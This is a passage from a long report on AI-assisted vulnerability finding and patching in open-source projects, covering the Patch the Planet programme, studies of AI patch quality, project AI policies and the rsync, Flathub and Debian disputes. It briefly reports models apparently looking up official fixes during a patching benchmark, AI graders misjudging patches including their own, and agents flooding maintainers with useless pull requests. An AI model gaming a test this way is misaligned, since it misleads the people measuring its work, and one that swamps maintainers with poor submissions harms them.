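| Confirmed, no patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| All issues found | 2,055 | 100% |

Two thirds of the issues had no patch, although the programme's main promise is to supply patches along with bug reports. Some projects, like Go, may have preferred to write their own, and the firm may write many of the others later. At six hours per fix, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 1,376 patches would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

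Every patch counts as either open or merged, with no category for patches that maintainers refused. Projects had merged about 70% of the patches written, but that share is a poor guide to how many they will eventually accept. The totals also don't separate vulnerabilities from minor bugs.

The programme's page has nine comments from participating maintainers, all favourable. One project had a security audit the year before and had since received AI reports from many strangers, yet the engineer found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another maintainer says that several audits and a large LLM search had missed some of the bugs, which were in obscure parts of the code. A third says the patches needed only "minor tweaks".

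The backlog is visible even in these comments. One maintainer, delighted with the precision of the findings, now has hundreds of reports to act on, though many came with proposed fixes. Another writes, "It will take us a while to get through them all." A lone maintainer might not welcome so many reports, though a well-staffed team probably would.

The least enthusiastic response, judging by what maintainers did rather than what they wrote, came from freenginx, a fork of the web server nginx. After the first week, its maintainers had fixed and closed five of the eight issues from Trail of Bits, but all three of the firm's pull requests were still open.

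### How good AI-written patches are

The programme would do harm if its patches were often wrong, since a bad patch can leave a vulnerability open while everyone believes it is fixed. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a test that suggested LLMs' patches are wrong most of the time. Two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that each required changes in several places. Each model made 20 attempts at each vulnerability for every combination of three set-ups and nine prompts, which produced 6,480 patches in total. The researchers excluded 400 because the model had apparently looked up the official fix.

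Only 26.0% of the remaining patches removed the vulnerability without damaging anything else. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or did both. The researchers had expected clean fixes in more than two thirds of cases.

Some of the prompts deliberately included false information about the cause of the bug or how to fix it. The models succeeded 15% of the time with those prompts, and 31% of the time when all the information was correct. This supports Patch the Planet's practice of having an engineer confirm the bug before anyone writes a patch. It also suggests that somebody still has to check the patch afterwards, since most attempts failed even with correct information.

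In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), the podcast host calls the work "a breath of fresh air" for its scientific approach. Trail of Bits objected that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching" and published its own data on patches by people and by agents, drawn from its consulting work and from Patch the Planet. Comparing the two is the right idea, because a failure rate for AI means little without one for people. But the firm sells expert review and chose the cases from its own work. Its data can show how patches turn out when specialists are involved, as they are in Patch the Planet, but a maintainer can't use it to predict the results of an unsupervised agent, which is closer to what 1Password tested.

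flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is a more detailed attack that accuses the company of deliberate deception. It doesn't establish that intent, and the paper itself disclosed most of the flaws that the post lists, but the flaws are serious. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fix as the right answer, but the first official fix for the Linux kernel contained a small bug, which the kernel's maintainers soon corrected. The models made the same mistake in 248 of 783 attempts, and the graders identified it 24 times.

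If graders overlook new bugs, the true share of clean patches may be even lower than 26%, so this criticism weakens 1Password's precise figures without making AI patches look any better. The post's better argument is that 1Password didn't measure a comparable success rate for humans. In the kernel example, human experts had made the same mistake one would fault the models for. In freenginx, the maintainers used their own fix instead of one from Trail of Bits, and their version let a client crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that experienced maintainers also get security fixes wrong.

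*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, comes closer to measuring a human baseline. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for real programming tasks, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. Since almost a third of the changes that were once good enough to merge failed a second review, 100% is not a fair human baseline for AI patches. The two studies measure different things, however, because METR's maintainers could object to the style of the code, while 1Password was asking whether the vulnerability was fixed.

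1Password's figures may also not apply to other kinds of bug. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) calls AI patching "a practical approach to fixing software vulnerabilities". The team, from Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of models and agent software on 63 crashes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Each agent received a log of the crash and an input that caused it, so it could test whether its patch stopped the crash. 1Password, by contrast, chose vulnerabilities that were complicated to fix and gave its models misleading advice in some runs. Most bugs in Patch the Planet are probably more like Team Atlanta's crashes, since engineers try to supply a reproducer with each one.

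1Password later acknowledged that its choice of settings and cost limits may have limited the models' performance. One attempt cost $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's. If about one patch in four is clean, a clean patch costs around ten dollars, but somebody has to identify it among the other three. AI graders were not reliable enough to do that in 1Password's test. In response to the study, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the code rather than by reading it, with experts as the final reviewers. The add-ons that Trail of Bits released for writing patches and testing for side effects take a similar approach.

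### Publicity, selection and staying power

An obvious complaint about Patch the Planet is that OpenAI gets credit for easing a problem that models like its own helped to create. The launch announcement says that AI is speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which leaves maintainers with more reports to sort through. It then promotes OpenAI's models with a long passage on what they found in the Linux kernel, Chrome and Safari under Daybreak, the wider security programme, though none of these is among the projects it names as initial participants in Patch the Planet. Maintainers also get used to a product they will have to pay for after six months if they want to keep it.

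The programme's defenders can answer that the models did not introduce the bugs, some of which were decades old. Trail of Bits wants to find them before attackers do. In one example from the announcement, OpenAI's staff found a flaw in Firefox during safety tests of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox then withdrew.

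This is a good reason to do the work, whatever OpenAI gets out of it, but it doesn't settle how much the company owes. If its models increase the number of reports every project receives, help for 72 codebases makes up for a small part of the extra work. OpenAI could reply that other companies' models would produce the reports anyway, though every AI company could make the same argument. Curl's experience partly supports that reply, since much of its queue came from Aisle and Anthropic's scanner found its worst bug of the year.

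The number 72 is also the basis for the complaint that the programme helps only the projects it selects. Hyrax (2026), a company that sells automated code review, points out that Trail of Bits engineers check AI-written patches for participants, while other projects have nobody to do so. Hyrax describes the gap fairly, though it is advertising its own product as the remedy. The programme can't give a week of an expert's time to each of the thousands of small packages that companies use.

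Choosing widely used projects spreads the benefit. A fix in Python's cryptography library reaches everyone who installs the new version, including people who maintain small packages that use it. Trail of Bits also publishes its methods and many of its tools. The methods are harder to pass on, because the firm advises that an agent needs an expert to define what counts as a bug and to verify the results. A maintainer without security training can install the add-ons in minutes and still be unable to tell whether a patch is right. For such a project, writing a clear threat model is probably the most useful practice to copy, since it requires knowledge of the software more than of attacks.

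Finally, the help may stop. OpenAI describes Trail of Bits' full commitment as an "initial surge", and the standard offer is one week of an engineer's time and six months of ChatGPT Pro. The programme was still growing in November, when it had expanded from 19 projects to 72 codebases. Trail of Bits has since reported using Codex to cut the time for backporting a fix from days to hours, but none of this commits either company to another year.

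OpenAI responds that the tests, harnesses and automated checks will remain useful after the engineers leave. This is most convincing for tools like zizmor at python.org, which examines each new change and needs little attention. A fuzzing harness needs more attention, because someone has to update it when the code changes and work out whether each crash it finds matters. After the engineer's week, the maintainer has to do this work again, as well as deal with any issues from the programme that are still unpatched.

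## How open-source projects have responded to LLMs

Patches from Patch the Planet often contain AI-written code, and some projects refuse such code on principle. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution rules of 1,000 popular projects on GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI. These examples come from their collection:

| Rule | Project | Its wording |
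|---|---|---|
| Ban | Aseprite, an image editor | "We're not going to merge code generated by AI or co-authored by AI." |
| Disclosure | pandas, a Python library for data analysis | "You must disclose that you used an automated tool in the contribution." |
| A person must understand the code | Ghostty, a terminal program | "The human-in-the-loop must fully understand all code." |
| Limits on who may contribute | uv, a tool that installs Python packages | "We do not allow autonomous agents." |
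| Open adoption | ClickHouse, a database | "You don't have to disclose your usage of AI." |

Many projects combine these rules. Ghostty also asks contributors which tool they used and how much of the work it did, and uv supports AI help as long as a person understands the result.

Bans differ in how much they cover. Aseprite bans code written even partly by AI. PostgREST, which turns a database into a web service, forbids any content created with AI assistance. Immich, a photo manager, says it bans LLM-generated changes because they need so much back-and-forth that they waste the maintainers' time. All these bans depend mainly on contributors' honesty, because reviewers often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change.

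Rules requiring contributors to disclose AI use help reviewers know when to look harder. Some apply only if AI produced a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, which leaves contributors to decide what counts. According to All Things Open, the Linux kernel, Fedora and LLVM have all adopted a line beginning "Assisted-by" in the record of each change. They preferred it to "Co-authored-by", which implies that a model can legally be an author.

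LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has one of the more detailed rules on human responsibility. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and check everything it produces before asking anyone else to. They count as the authors and must be able to answer questions about the change. The policy also uses Eghbal's idea of the extractive contribution. LLVM bars agents that post without a person's approval, and it forbids using AI on the easy issues it sets aside for beginners to learn from.

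Other projects screen contributors before reviewing their code. Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, released Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses it keeps a list of people it trusts, and newcomers can't take part until somebody there vouches for them. The project can also block people by denouncing them, and can use other projects' lists. Vouch saves maintainers from reading unsolicited changes, whether good or bad. It also makes contributing harder for honest newcomers who don't know anybody, and someone on the list can still send careless AI-written code.

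Paolo Melchiorre, a director of the Django Software Foundation, described a lighter test on Talk Python To Me (2026). A project run by Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, experimented with closing every pull request automatically and asking the sender to explain why it should be reopened. Bots did this badly. Melchiorre also discussed Jazzband, a collective that maintained popular Python packages and decided to shut down. Jazzband had long been short of maintainers, and the flood of AI pull requests hastened its closure.

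### How common each rule is

Of the 118 policies, Hora and Robbes classed 60 as welcoming AI help, 32 as permitting it and 26 as discouraging it. The last group includes outright bans and milder statements, such as that of the social network Mastodon, which says only that it generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions. The most common condition is a human in the loop, which 88 policies require. The researchers counted 60 policies as requiring disclosure, but these include that of the app framework Electron, which only says "We encourage disclosure". The other 882 projects had no AI policy in the places the researchers looked, so most popular projects presumably still leave the decision to whoever reviews the change.

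RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, which Melchiorre discussed with Talk Python host Michael Kennedy, surveys 86 foundations and projects, 72 of which have a formal policy. Kennedy read from its charts that about 55% permit AI contributions, 25% ban them and the rest are undecided. That is roughly 47, 22 and 17 organisations.

Kate Holterhoff, an analyst at RedMonk, began her survey in February 2026 with 32 organisations and added others that readers emailed her about, which makes the share of bans less reliable than it looks. One batch of suggestions in April named nine organisations, six of which RedMonk lists as examples of bans. The survey also counts a foundation that hosts hundreds of projects the same as a single program. Still, about a quarter of the policies in each collection oppose AI contributions, although the two studies chose their projects in different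 ways.

Holterhoff also rated how much each policy stresses quality, copyright and ethics, and found that most put quality and the burden on reviewers first. The ratings are her own reading of the policies, although Kennedy spoke as if Holterhoff had asked the projects for their reasons. A project whose members object mainly on ethical grounds might still write a policy about quality, because more people would accept it.

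### The rsync dispute

Andrew Tridgell created rsync, left it to another maintainer for most of its life and took charge again in 2024. At first he worked slowly and by hand, partly on safer ways for the program to open files. Then he began to receive large numbers of AI-generated security reports and turned to AI tools to help him keep up.

On 20 May 2026 he published version 3.4.3, which fixed six vulnerabilities (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.4.3 released*). It also contained regressions, which broke things that had worked before. Eight days later, a user complained on Mastodon that their incremental backups, which copy only what has changed, had stopped working, and that going back to version 3.4.1 fixed the problem. Looking for the cause, the user found 36 changes made since version 3.4.1 by Tridgell and Anthropic's Claude.

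Tridgell replied to the growing anger in a blog post. According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, he said that Claude had helped with parts of a new test suite and that he had cross-checked its work with Codex and Google's Gemini. A LINUX Unplugged host read through the changes and found that Claude had done somewhat more. Tridgell had devised the safer methods himself, and Claude had applied them elsewhere in the code and helped with security fixes, tests and documentation. The host saw no sign of a large rewrite by Claude and counted roughly nine regressions among some 77 issues that Tridgell had worked on.

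The fiercest argument took place under a GitHub issue opened on 30 May. The issue contained only a screenshot of a Mastodon post criticising the use of Claude, with no bug report, and it drew 329 comments. Some were thoughtful, but one person posted drawings of themselves strangling the maintainer.

OSnews made a more serious case against Tridgell. Within a few weeks, the rsync project added 16,000 lines and removed 6,000 in a program of about 65,000 lines that most people considered finished. Users of a backup tool have good reason to want it to change slowly, whoever writes the changes. But a commenter on the site pointed out that most of the new code seems to be tests, which don't run when someone makes a backup. Tridgell, who is retired, had "absolutely no regrets" about using AI and wrote that he would rather be sailing than fixing security problems in rsync.

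It is harder to say whether Claude caused the regressions. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) compares the number of bugs per ten changes across rsync's releases, and attributes the regressions to the unusually large number of changes Tridgell had to make because AI found more security holes. One commenter it quotes traced a reported failure to a coding error from 2007 that a security fix had exposed. The explanation is plausible, but few releases made with Claude's help existed in June, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect. Dividing by the number of changes also leaves out part of the complaint, because if AI lets one maintainer make three times as many changes with the same error rate, users get three times as many bugs.

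Some objectors forked the project. The creator of one fork explained in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, that it started from version 3.4.1 because that was reportedly the last version without LLM code. An early commenter mocked the fork for changing only the introductory text file, and another asked whether its creator planned to fix the open security issues. The question was fair because version 3.4.1 had all six vulnerabilities that Tridgell had just fixed. Other critics recommended openrsync, a separate program that the OpenBSD project wrote and Apple now ships. Tridgell ran his new test suite on openrsync, which failed 85 of 98 tests. But he wrote the suite for his own program, so some failures may concern features that openrsync was never meant to offer.

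On 8 June, Tridgell (2026) apologised for the regressions in his announcement *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*. He also set up a private mailing list of volunteers to test the next big security release, and published patches for two older versions so that Linux distributions could take the fixes without the other changes. Tridgell (2026) announced the security release in August, in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*. According to the project's account, which FreeBSD reproduces, the 33 vulnerabilities were found through an audit, fuzzing and reports from outside researchers. Each fix has a test that fails on the old code.

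The extra testing didn't prevent all regressions. Version 3.5.1 repaired several that 3.5.0 had introduced, according to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-source file sync tool rsync 3.5.2 fixes a CPU exhaustion flaw* that the latest release, 3.5.2, came out in early November and fixed a flaw that let a stranger exhaust a server's CPU. So the original project is still fixing vulnerabilities at a pace any fork would have to match.

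### Flathub's ban

Flathub is a site where Linux users get applications, and volunteers review developers' submissions. In late May 2026, it changed its policy to forbid AI in the applications and the submission process. A reviewer explained that unpleasant exchanges with entitled submitters "went through the roof in the last month", and added, "I'm tired." Applications already published on Flathub could stay.

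The rule is less strict than it sounds. When someone asked whether it covered an application whose developer had used an editor's autocomplete, a Flathub member said autocomplete was unlikely to matter unless it had written the whole application. The hosts of LINUX Unplugged expected light enforcement, mainly against submissions nobody intends to maintain.

They still had several objections. Reviewers can't inspect the code of closed-source applications, so the ban is easier to enforce against developers who publish theirs. It also excludes people who have only recently become able to write a small, useful program for a few others like themselves. And Linux has fewer desktop applications than its rivals, whose owners are likely to promote AI-built ones. These are reasons to want more applications, but Flathub's reviewers lacked the time to deal with the people submitting them. People can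 still publish useful AI-built programs elsewhere, though fewer users will find them there.

### Debian's vote

Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, settled its policy on AI-assisted contributions with a vote of its developers. In February 2026, Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft that would have allowed AI help on certain conditions (Nussbaum, *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). He disclosed that he had improved the draft with AI tools, one of which had suggested a clause. By August, developers had eight proposals to choose from, and Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) sets out the argument for each.

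Matthias Geiger proposed a complete ban on AI-assisted contributions, to be written into the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of principles. He gave four main reasons:

- **Copyright:** Nobody knows for certain who owns LLM output or which licences apply to it, and Debian rejects human work with the same problem.
- **Quality:** Debian's packaging rules have changed over the years, so a model mixes old practices with new ones, and a beginner can't tell them apart.
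- **Community:** Newcomers who depend on an LLM tire out their reviewers and don't learn enough to replace them one day.
- **Ethics:** AI companies take training data without regard to licences, and their automated downloads have overloaded Debian's websites.

Two other proposals discouraged AI without banning it. Ian Jackson's would have required people to write all their messages to other people themselves, and Holger Levsen's was based mainly on AI's damage to the climate.

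On the other side, Pierre-Elliott Bécue argued that AI use was already common and that a ban would be unenforceable and counter-productive. Marc Haber wrote that the tools can save volunteers time for work that needs judgment. On enforcement, Geiger answered that a ban would express the community's intent and that he trusted its members to follow it. Such a ban would change what honest developers do, but they are also the people most likely to check AI output carefully.

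The permissive proposals addressed worries about quality by requiring contributors to understand what they submit. This requirement helps less with Geiger's third point, because a reviewer who doesn't know a newcomer has to spend scarce time finding out whether the newcomer understands the change.

Voting ended on 28 August, and Haber's proposal won. Debian now neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors have to understand, review and test what they submit, discuss bulk changes in advance and keep confidential information away from outside AI services. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, the resolution encourages but doesn't require disclosure, so reviewers have no more information than before. *Debian General Resolution* (2026), an AI-assisted comparison of the options by the proposer of one of them, places the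 winning proposal at the most permissive end of its scale.

The result doesn't show how many developers dislike AI, because voters ranked the options and someone who wanted a ban could still have helped Haber's proposal beat another. Hertzog, a developer who found the choice hard, was glad that the ballot was secret (*Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, 2026).

Even Geiger's ban would have covered only Debian's own work. Most of what Debian distributes comes from other projects, and he exempted those and their security fixes. This exemption soon proved important for rsync. In May someone had asked Debian to consider returning to a version from before the LLM changes. In September Debian's rsync maintainer instead chose version 3.5.0 for the current stable release, because the alternative was to backport 33 fixes one by one.

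In *Debian, IA, vibe coding & rsync*, Sibaud (2026) doubts that anyone can still avoid AI-assisted software altogether. People who disliked systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, made a fork of Debian without it, but they had to replace only one component, and alternatives already existed. Nobody has a full list of the programs that contain AI-written changes, and many of those programs have no substitute.

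### Refusing the code but accepting the bug report

Several of these objections concern AI-written code and don't apply to a bug that an AI found. A bug report usually adds no code to the project, so it raises no question about who owns the code. If a maintainer writes the fix, someone at the project also understands it. Maintainers still have to check reports and fix bugs, which was curl's main difficulty, and some people oppose AI of any kind on ethical grounds. One objector, replying to monsieuricon, who posts on a social network for Linux kernel developers, wrote that they would oppose LLMs even if the output were perfect.

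A proposal on Debian's ballot would have made this distinction a rule. Under Gard Spreemann's "Debian is created by humans", developers could have used AI for assistance but not contributed its output. They could have asked a model to look for vulnerabilities, for example, and then fixed them by hand. Go's arrangement with Patch the Planet, which covers issues but not patches, comes closest to a working example, though Go's maintainers may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

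A policy of refusing AI-written fixes is easiest to sustain in a project with plenty of maintainers, because they have to write every fix without AI. Tridgell, who was retired and had a long queue of security reports, decided he couldn't fix them all by hand.

### What surveys of developers show

Surveys suggest that programmers are divided over AI, but the results don't separate open-source maintainers from other programmers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey. In the figures Sibaud cites, about 60% were favourable to AI, 20% were unfavourable and the rest were unsure or indifferent. Only 33% trusted it, while 46% distrusted it. Many developers evidently like tools whose answers they don't trust, which is consistent with the policies that allow AI but require a human check.

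State of Devs 2026 found an even split between positive and negative views of AI. Sibaud doesn't give the number of respondents, and the two surveys drew different groups of volunteers, so the figures don't show that opinion worsened between them. Environmental damage came first among the risks of AI in State of Devs, followed by job losses and the spread of AI slop.

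## The "two wolves" and other explanations of the split

In a popular fable, often described as Cherokee, a grandfather tells his grandson that two wolves are fighting inside him, one angry and greedy, the other kind and honest. The boy asks which will win, and the grandfather says the one he feeds. The Samuels episode takes its title from this image. In his notes, Bennett refers to a dichotomy behind the quarrel over LLMs but doesn't name its two sides.

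In the fable, both wolves live in one person, but people who argue about AI more often describe two camps. If every developer belongs to a camp, someone who rejects AI-written code will probably reject AI-written bug reports too, and will still do so next year. If the conflict is instead between motives within each person, the same developer may welcome AI for one job and refuse it for another.

In 2025, Daniel Stenberg condemned AI slop but praised Joshua Rogers's AI-assisted findings. A single motive can explain both reactions. He wanted to fix curl's bugs without wasting his team's time, and only Rogers's lists helped with that. Mixed behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an inner conflict.

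### What any two-sided explanation assumes

Whatever the two sides are, an explanation of this form needs three premises:

1. Opinion on LLMs is polarized, with most people strongly for or strongly against.
2. A single difference, either between people or between motives, separates the two responses.
3. That difference causes the responses, and isn't just a reason people give afterwards.

If all three are true, the dichotomy explains the split.

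The premise about polarization is doubtful. The loudest arguments, such as the one over rsync, were polarized, but most written policies on AI allow it with conditions. In RedMonk's *Don’t Submit Code You Don’t Understand*, Angie Byron, who leads applied AI at the website-building system Drupal, describes a spectrum from people who oppose AI on moral grounds to people who want to use it for everything. Everyone in between, she says, is "just kind of like scared" and unsure what it means. Frightened, undecided people write fewer angry comments, so an outsider who reads the comments will see more polarization than there is.

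The other two premises depend on what the difference is. In the most developed published explanation, it is between people who love writing code and people who want the result.

### Craft and result

Les Orchard, a web developer, proposed this division in an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in March. Orchard calls the two groups "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people". Before AI, both groups used the same editors and languages and wrote their code by hand, so nobody could see that their motives differed. Now developers show their motives by either letting a machine write the code while they concentrate on directing what it builds, or insisting on writing it themselves. Orchard remembers a similar division in his college mathematics and computing classes, where some students loved proofs for their own sake and others liked the material only once they could apply it.

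This would explain why people who had worked together happily for years suddenly disagreed. It would also explain why productivity figures persuade so few opponents, since people who enjoy the work itself have little reason to care that a tool makes it faster.

Good programmers can be on either side of the division. Tsai (2026) quotes the writer John Gruber, who places it "within the ranks of talented, considerate craftsperson developers". Both sides can also be unhappy, since someone who mainly wants results can still dislike what AI is doing to programming. In the same extracts, Orchard says that he is grieving too, but for the economy and culture that surrounded writing code, whereas two other programmers he discusses, Randall and Lawson, mourn the craft itself.

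Orchard's claim that the divide was always there is harder to establish. His evidence is his memory of classmates, and a developer who already dislikes AI may now describe an attachment to craft that they would never have mentioned in 2019. Open source volunteers don't write code for the salary, so if Orchard is right, more of them should be craft-lovers and fewer should accept AI than among paid programmers. Debian relies mainly on volunteers, yet its developers voted to allow AI. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because it comes from a single ranked vote.

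Maintaining a project also involves pleasures that don't fit either side. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, blogs as apenwarr. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026), a panel discussion he published, he says the enjoyable part of a maintainer's job is working with people, building something and deciding what ought to exist. He puts that part at about 10%, and the rest is angry posts, triage and poor submissions. He thinks AI can take over most of the rest, which would give even a maintainer who loves the work a reason to welcome AI.

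But AI also threatens one of the pleasures on his list, working with people. Byron points out that maintainers can no longer tell whether a contributor is a person or an agent acting for one. They used to be able to take an annoying newcomer aside and explain how the project does things, but they have nobody to talk to if an agent sends 47 useless pull requests.

### Identity and standing

Byron's account emphasizes identity more than the enjoyment of writing code. For many years she was one of the developers who could approve changes to Drupal's core. At the project's conference in Chicago in March, she listened to a keynote about AI among people who had worked on Drupal for 15 or 20 years. She says that being a Drupal developer was their "core identity" and that they were "freaking out" about what AI meant for them.

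A developer can feel this without caring much about programming itself. Drupal does many things in unusual ways, and some of the knowledge needed to work on it exists only in veterans' heads. The project also turns contributions into reputation and money. Maintainers award credit for work on each issue, contributors can assign that credit to their employer or client, and Drupal's marketplace ranks companies by their credit. Even before AI, people tried to game this system with floods of trivial documentation fixes. When anyone can generate a plausible contribution in minutes, a long record of contributions becomes less informative about the contributor.

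If this explanation is right, the people with the most invested in a project should resist AI most. Byron herself is an exception. She became a manager and stopped programming long ago, and says the new tools let her code again. Tridgell and Stenberg also have decades of work behind them, and they use AI or accept its findings. Perhaps people with secure reputations have less to lose than a developer whose living depends on being one of the few who understand a particular system.

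Byron has started two projects to make the change less threatening. One is a weekly club where Drupal developers can admit that they don't understand AI and show each other what they have tried. The other collects the veterans' unwritten knowledge in files that both AI agents and newcomers can use. The files should improve contributions, but they may also make the veterans' fears come true, because their knowledge is no longer a reason to hire them once everyone's agent has it.

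### Training data and the companies behind the models

Some objections would remain even if AI made programming more enjoyable and threatened nobody's job. Matthias Geiger raised two in Debian, about the licences of training data and the ownership of AI output. Glyph, in *Programming Isn’t Special*, asks why programmers don't object as loudly as other creative workers. Writers went on strike for protection against AI, thousands of artists signed open letters, and creative industry groups went to court over copyright. Many experienced programmers use AI anyway, although Glyph thinks it is making them miserable. He argues that programmers are artists too and should behave accordingly.

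Unlike novelists, open-source authors have already given everyone permission to copy their work, but with conditions. The MIT licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a substantial part of the code to keep the author's copyright notice, and the GPL requires people who distribute a modified version to do so under the same licence. Someone can be happy to share code on these terms and still object to a model that reproduces it without meeting them.

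Glyph's comparison with artists combines this grievance with love of the craft, but a person can have one without the other. A model trained only on code whose authors had agreed would satisfy many people who object to the training, but people who love the craft would still have less code to write. Who owns the output is a separate question. A distribution such as Debian has to know that it may legally pass on every file it publishes. A clear court ruling could settle that worry without making anyone feel better about how the companies got the data.

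Other people distrust AI companies more generally. Byron asks her listeners to imagine a left-leaning developer who believes in open-source values, distrusts AI and is told that the cure for AI slop is more AI. Even Pennarun, who is optimistic about AI, compares the companies to arms dealers selling to both attackers and defenders. Another speaker on his panel, the head of the scheduling company Cal.com, complained that he had no access to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic was then releasing only to selected users. He said Mythos might be able to break his software completely, and he had no good way to defend against it. Pennarun considered the restriction a gift because it gave defenders time to fix their code, though he suspected that marketing was part of the reason.

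Dependence on these companies also costs money. In a FreeBSD forum thread, *Low-resource open source developers pretty much screwed now*, one participant complains that a $20-a-month subscription doesn't go far, so hobbyists now need either a more expensive one or about $3,500 worth of hardware to run a model themselves. Another replies that nobody needs an LLM to program as a hobby, and that doing without one will make people better developers. That is reasonable for someone who programs for pleasure, but less useful to a maintainer who has to defend a project against attackers with LLM subscriptions.

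Distrust of AI companies may also affect how people receive Samuels's explanation. In October, *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* (Harrison, 2026) described reported talks between OpenAI and Trail of Bits, Samuels's employer. If OpenAI buys the firm, it will belong to one of the companies whose conduct is in dispute. His explanation could still be right, but AI companies have an interest in explanations based on developers' temperaments, because these don't require the companies to change anything.

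### Who does the reviewing

The simplest explanation is that developers judge AI by their own experience of it, which can differ even if their character and values don't. Jason Brooks, a manager at Red Hat, argues in RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), an interview his employer sponsored, that writing code now takes almost no effort but getting another person to accept it still takes a lot. People who send AI-generated work get most of the benefit, while people who review it do most of the work. The same developer could therefore like AI when writing a patch for somebody else's project and hate it when reviewing patches sent to their own.

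This fits Flathub well, since its reviewers introduced the ban after a month of exhausting submissions. It fits rsync less well, because Tridgell was doing the reviewing there and chose to use AI, while many of his angriest critics had never had to review a change to rsync. They did face the risk that their backups would fail, but that doesn't explain an objection to Claude's name on changes that had broken nothing.

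If the work of reviewing patches is the main problem, opposition should fall as that work does. Brian Proffitt, Brooks's colleague, is adding what he calls human speed bumps, forms on which contributors state whether AI wrote their patch and, if so, what prompt they used. Pennarun would go further by having AI review each submission, send it back for correction and show the maintainer only the submissions that pass. He concedes that someone has to set this up, and few maintainers have had time. Byron's distrustful developer would refuse AI review anyway.

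### Old models and old arguments about quality

Some of the disagreement may come from people having used different products. Byron describes developers who tried ChatGPT once in 2023, found it bad and decided never to go back, while others work daily with the newest agents. Where developers live also widens the gap. She says AI work in San Francisco is like science fiction compared with what people see in an average European town, and many Drupal developers live in Europe.

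By contrast, Mike McQuaid, who leads the package manager Homebrew, writes in *Why Open Source Maintainers Thrive in the LLM Era* that he began paying for AI tools after engineers he respected found them valuable. By 2025, he thought the paid versions made up far fewer facts. He compares an LLM to a first-time contributor, whose work may be useful but needs checking. Maintainers have plenty of practice checking such work, which may help explain why some of them adapted quickly.

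Reports to curl went from mostly false in 2025 to mostly true in 2026, so an opinion of AI could go out of date quickly. But Rogers got excellent results in 2025, while other people were still sending slop, so the user's skill mattered as well as the model. Better models also will not win over people like Geiger, whose objections go well beyond quality.

The blogger purplesyringa, in *ai discourse is a joke*, thinks that AI is only the catalyst for an older argument between the two sides about how much low quality is acceptable. In this account, some people want to be first to market, so they found a startup, hire junior programmers and use LLMs. Others want a product that works, so they hire experienced developers and avoid AI-written code.

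The argument is persuasive about startups, but it depends on the assumption that using AI means accepting lower quality. In security work, AI can raise quality, as curl's many repaired vulnerabilities suggest. Both sides in the rsync dispute wanted quality. The critics most feared an update that broke their backups, while Tridgell most feared leaving security holes for attackers. AI had made each side's fear more pressing.

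Orchard's dichotomy can cover some of these rival explanations. If craft means care as well as enjoyment, the dichotomy includes purplesyringa's argument about quality and the part of Byron's account about pride in a hard-won skill. It can't cover the objections to training data, the distrust of AI companies, the burden of review or the effect of having used a poor model. These could lead even a person who cares only about results to reject AI.

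### Three hard cases

The explanations are easier to tell apart in cases where they disagree.

If craft-lovers form a camp in the split over LLMs, no maintainer should both love the craft and use AI for security fixes. Tridgell is close to an example, since he kept the design work on rsync's fixes for himself, although he would rather have been sailing. Mike Herschel, a Drupal developer at Byron's club, may be a better example. While working on a new visual theme, he needed a tool to compare pages before and after each change. He knew nothing about such tools, so he had Claude write one. He then split his own contribution into pieces small enough for people to review, and later used the tool to find problems in Drupal's core.

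Both men kept the work that depended on their own judgment and delegated other work. The craft explanation can still hold if it applies to tasks instead of people, which brings it closer to the fable. But then it predicts much less, because one first has to know which tasks each developer cares about.

Gard Spreemann's proposal to Debian would have banned AI-written code but allowed the project to accept bugs found by AI. Love of the craft easily explains this position, because people would still write all the code, and so does uncertainty about who owns AI output. Concern about quality could explain it too, since a project might reasonably trust AI to find bugs before trusting it to fix them.

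The objection to training data explains the policy less well. Someone who believes a company built its model by breaking licences might refuse to benefit from it in any form. They could defend the policy by saying that they aren't running the model themselves, and that ignoring a real vulnerability would hurt their users, not the company. But that is a compromise between two principles, which the objection to training data alone wouldn't have predicted.

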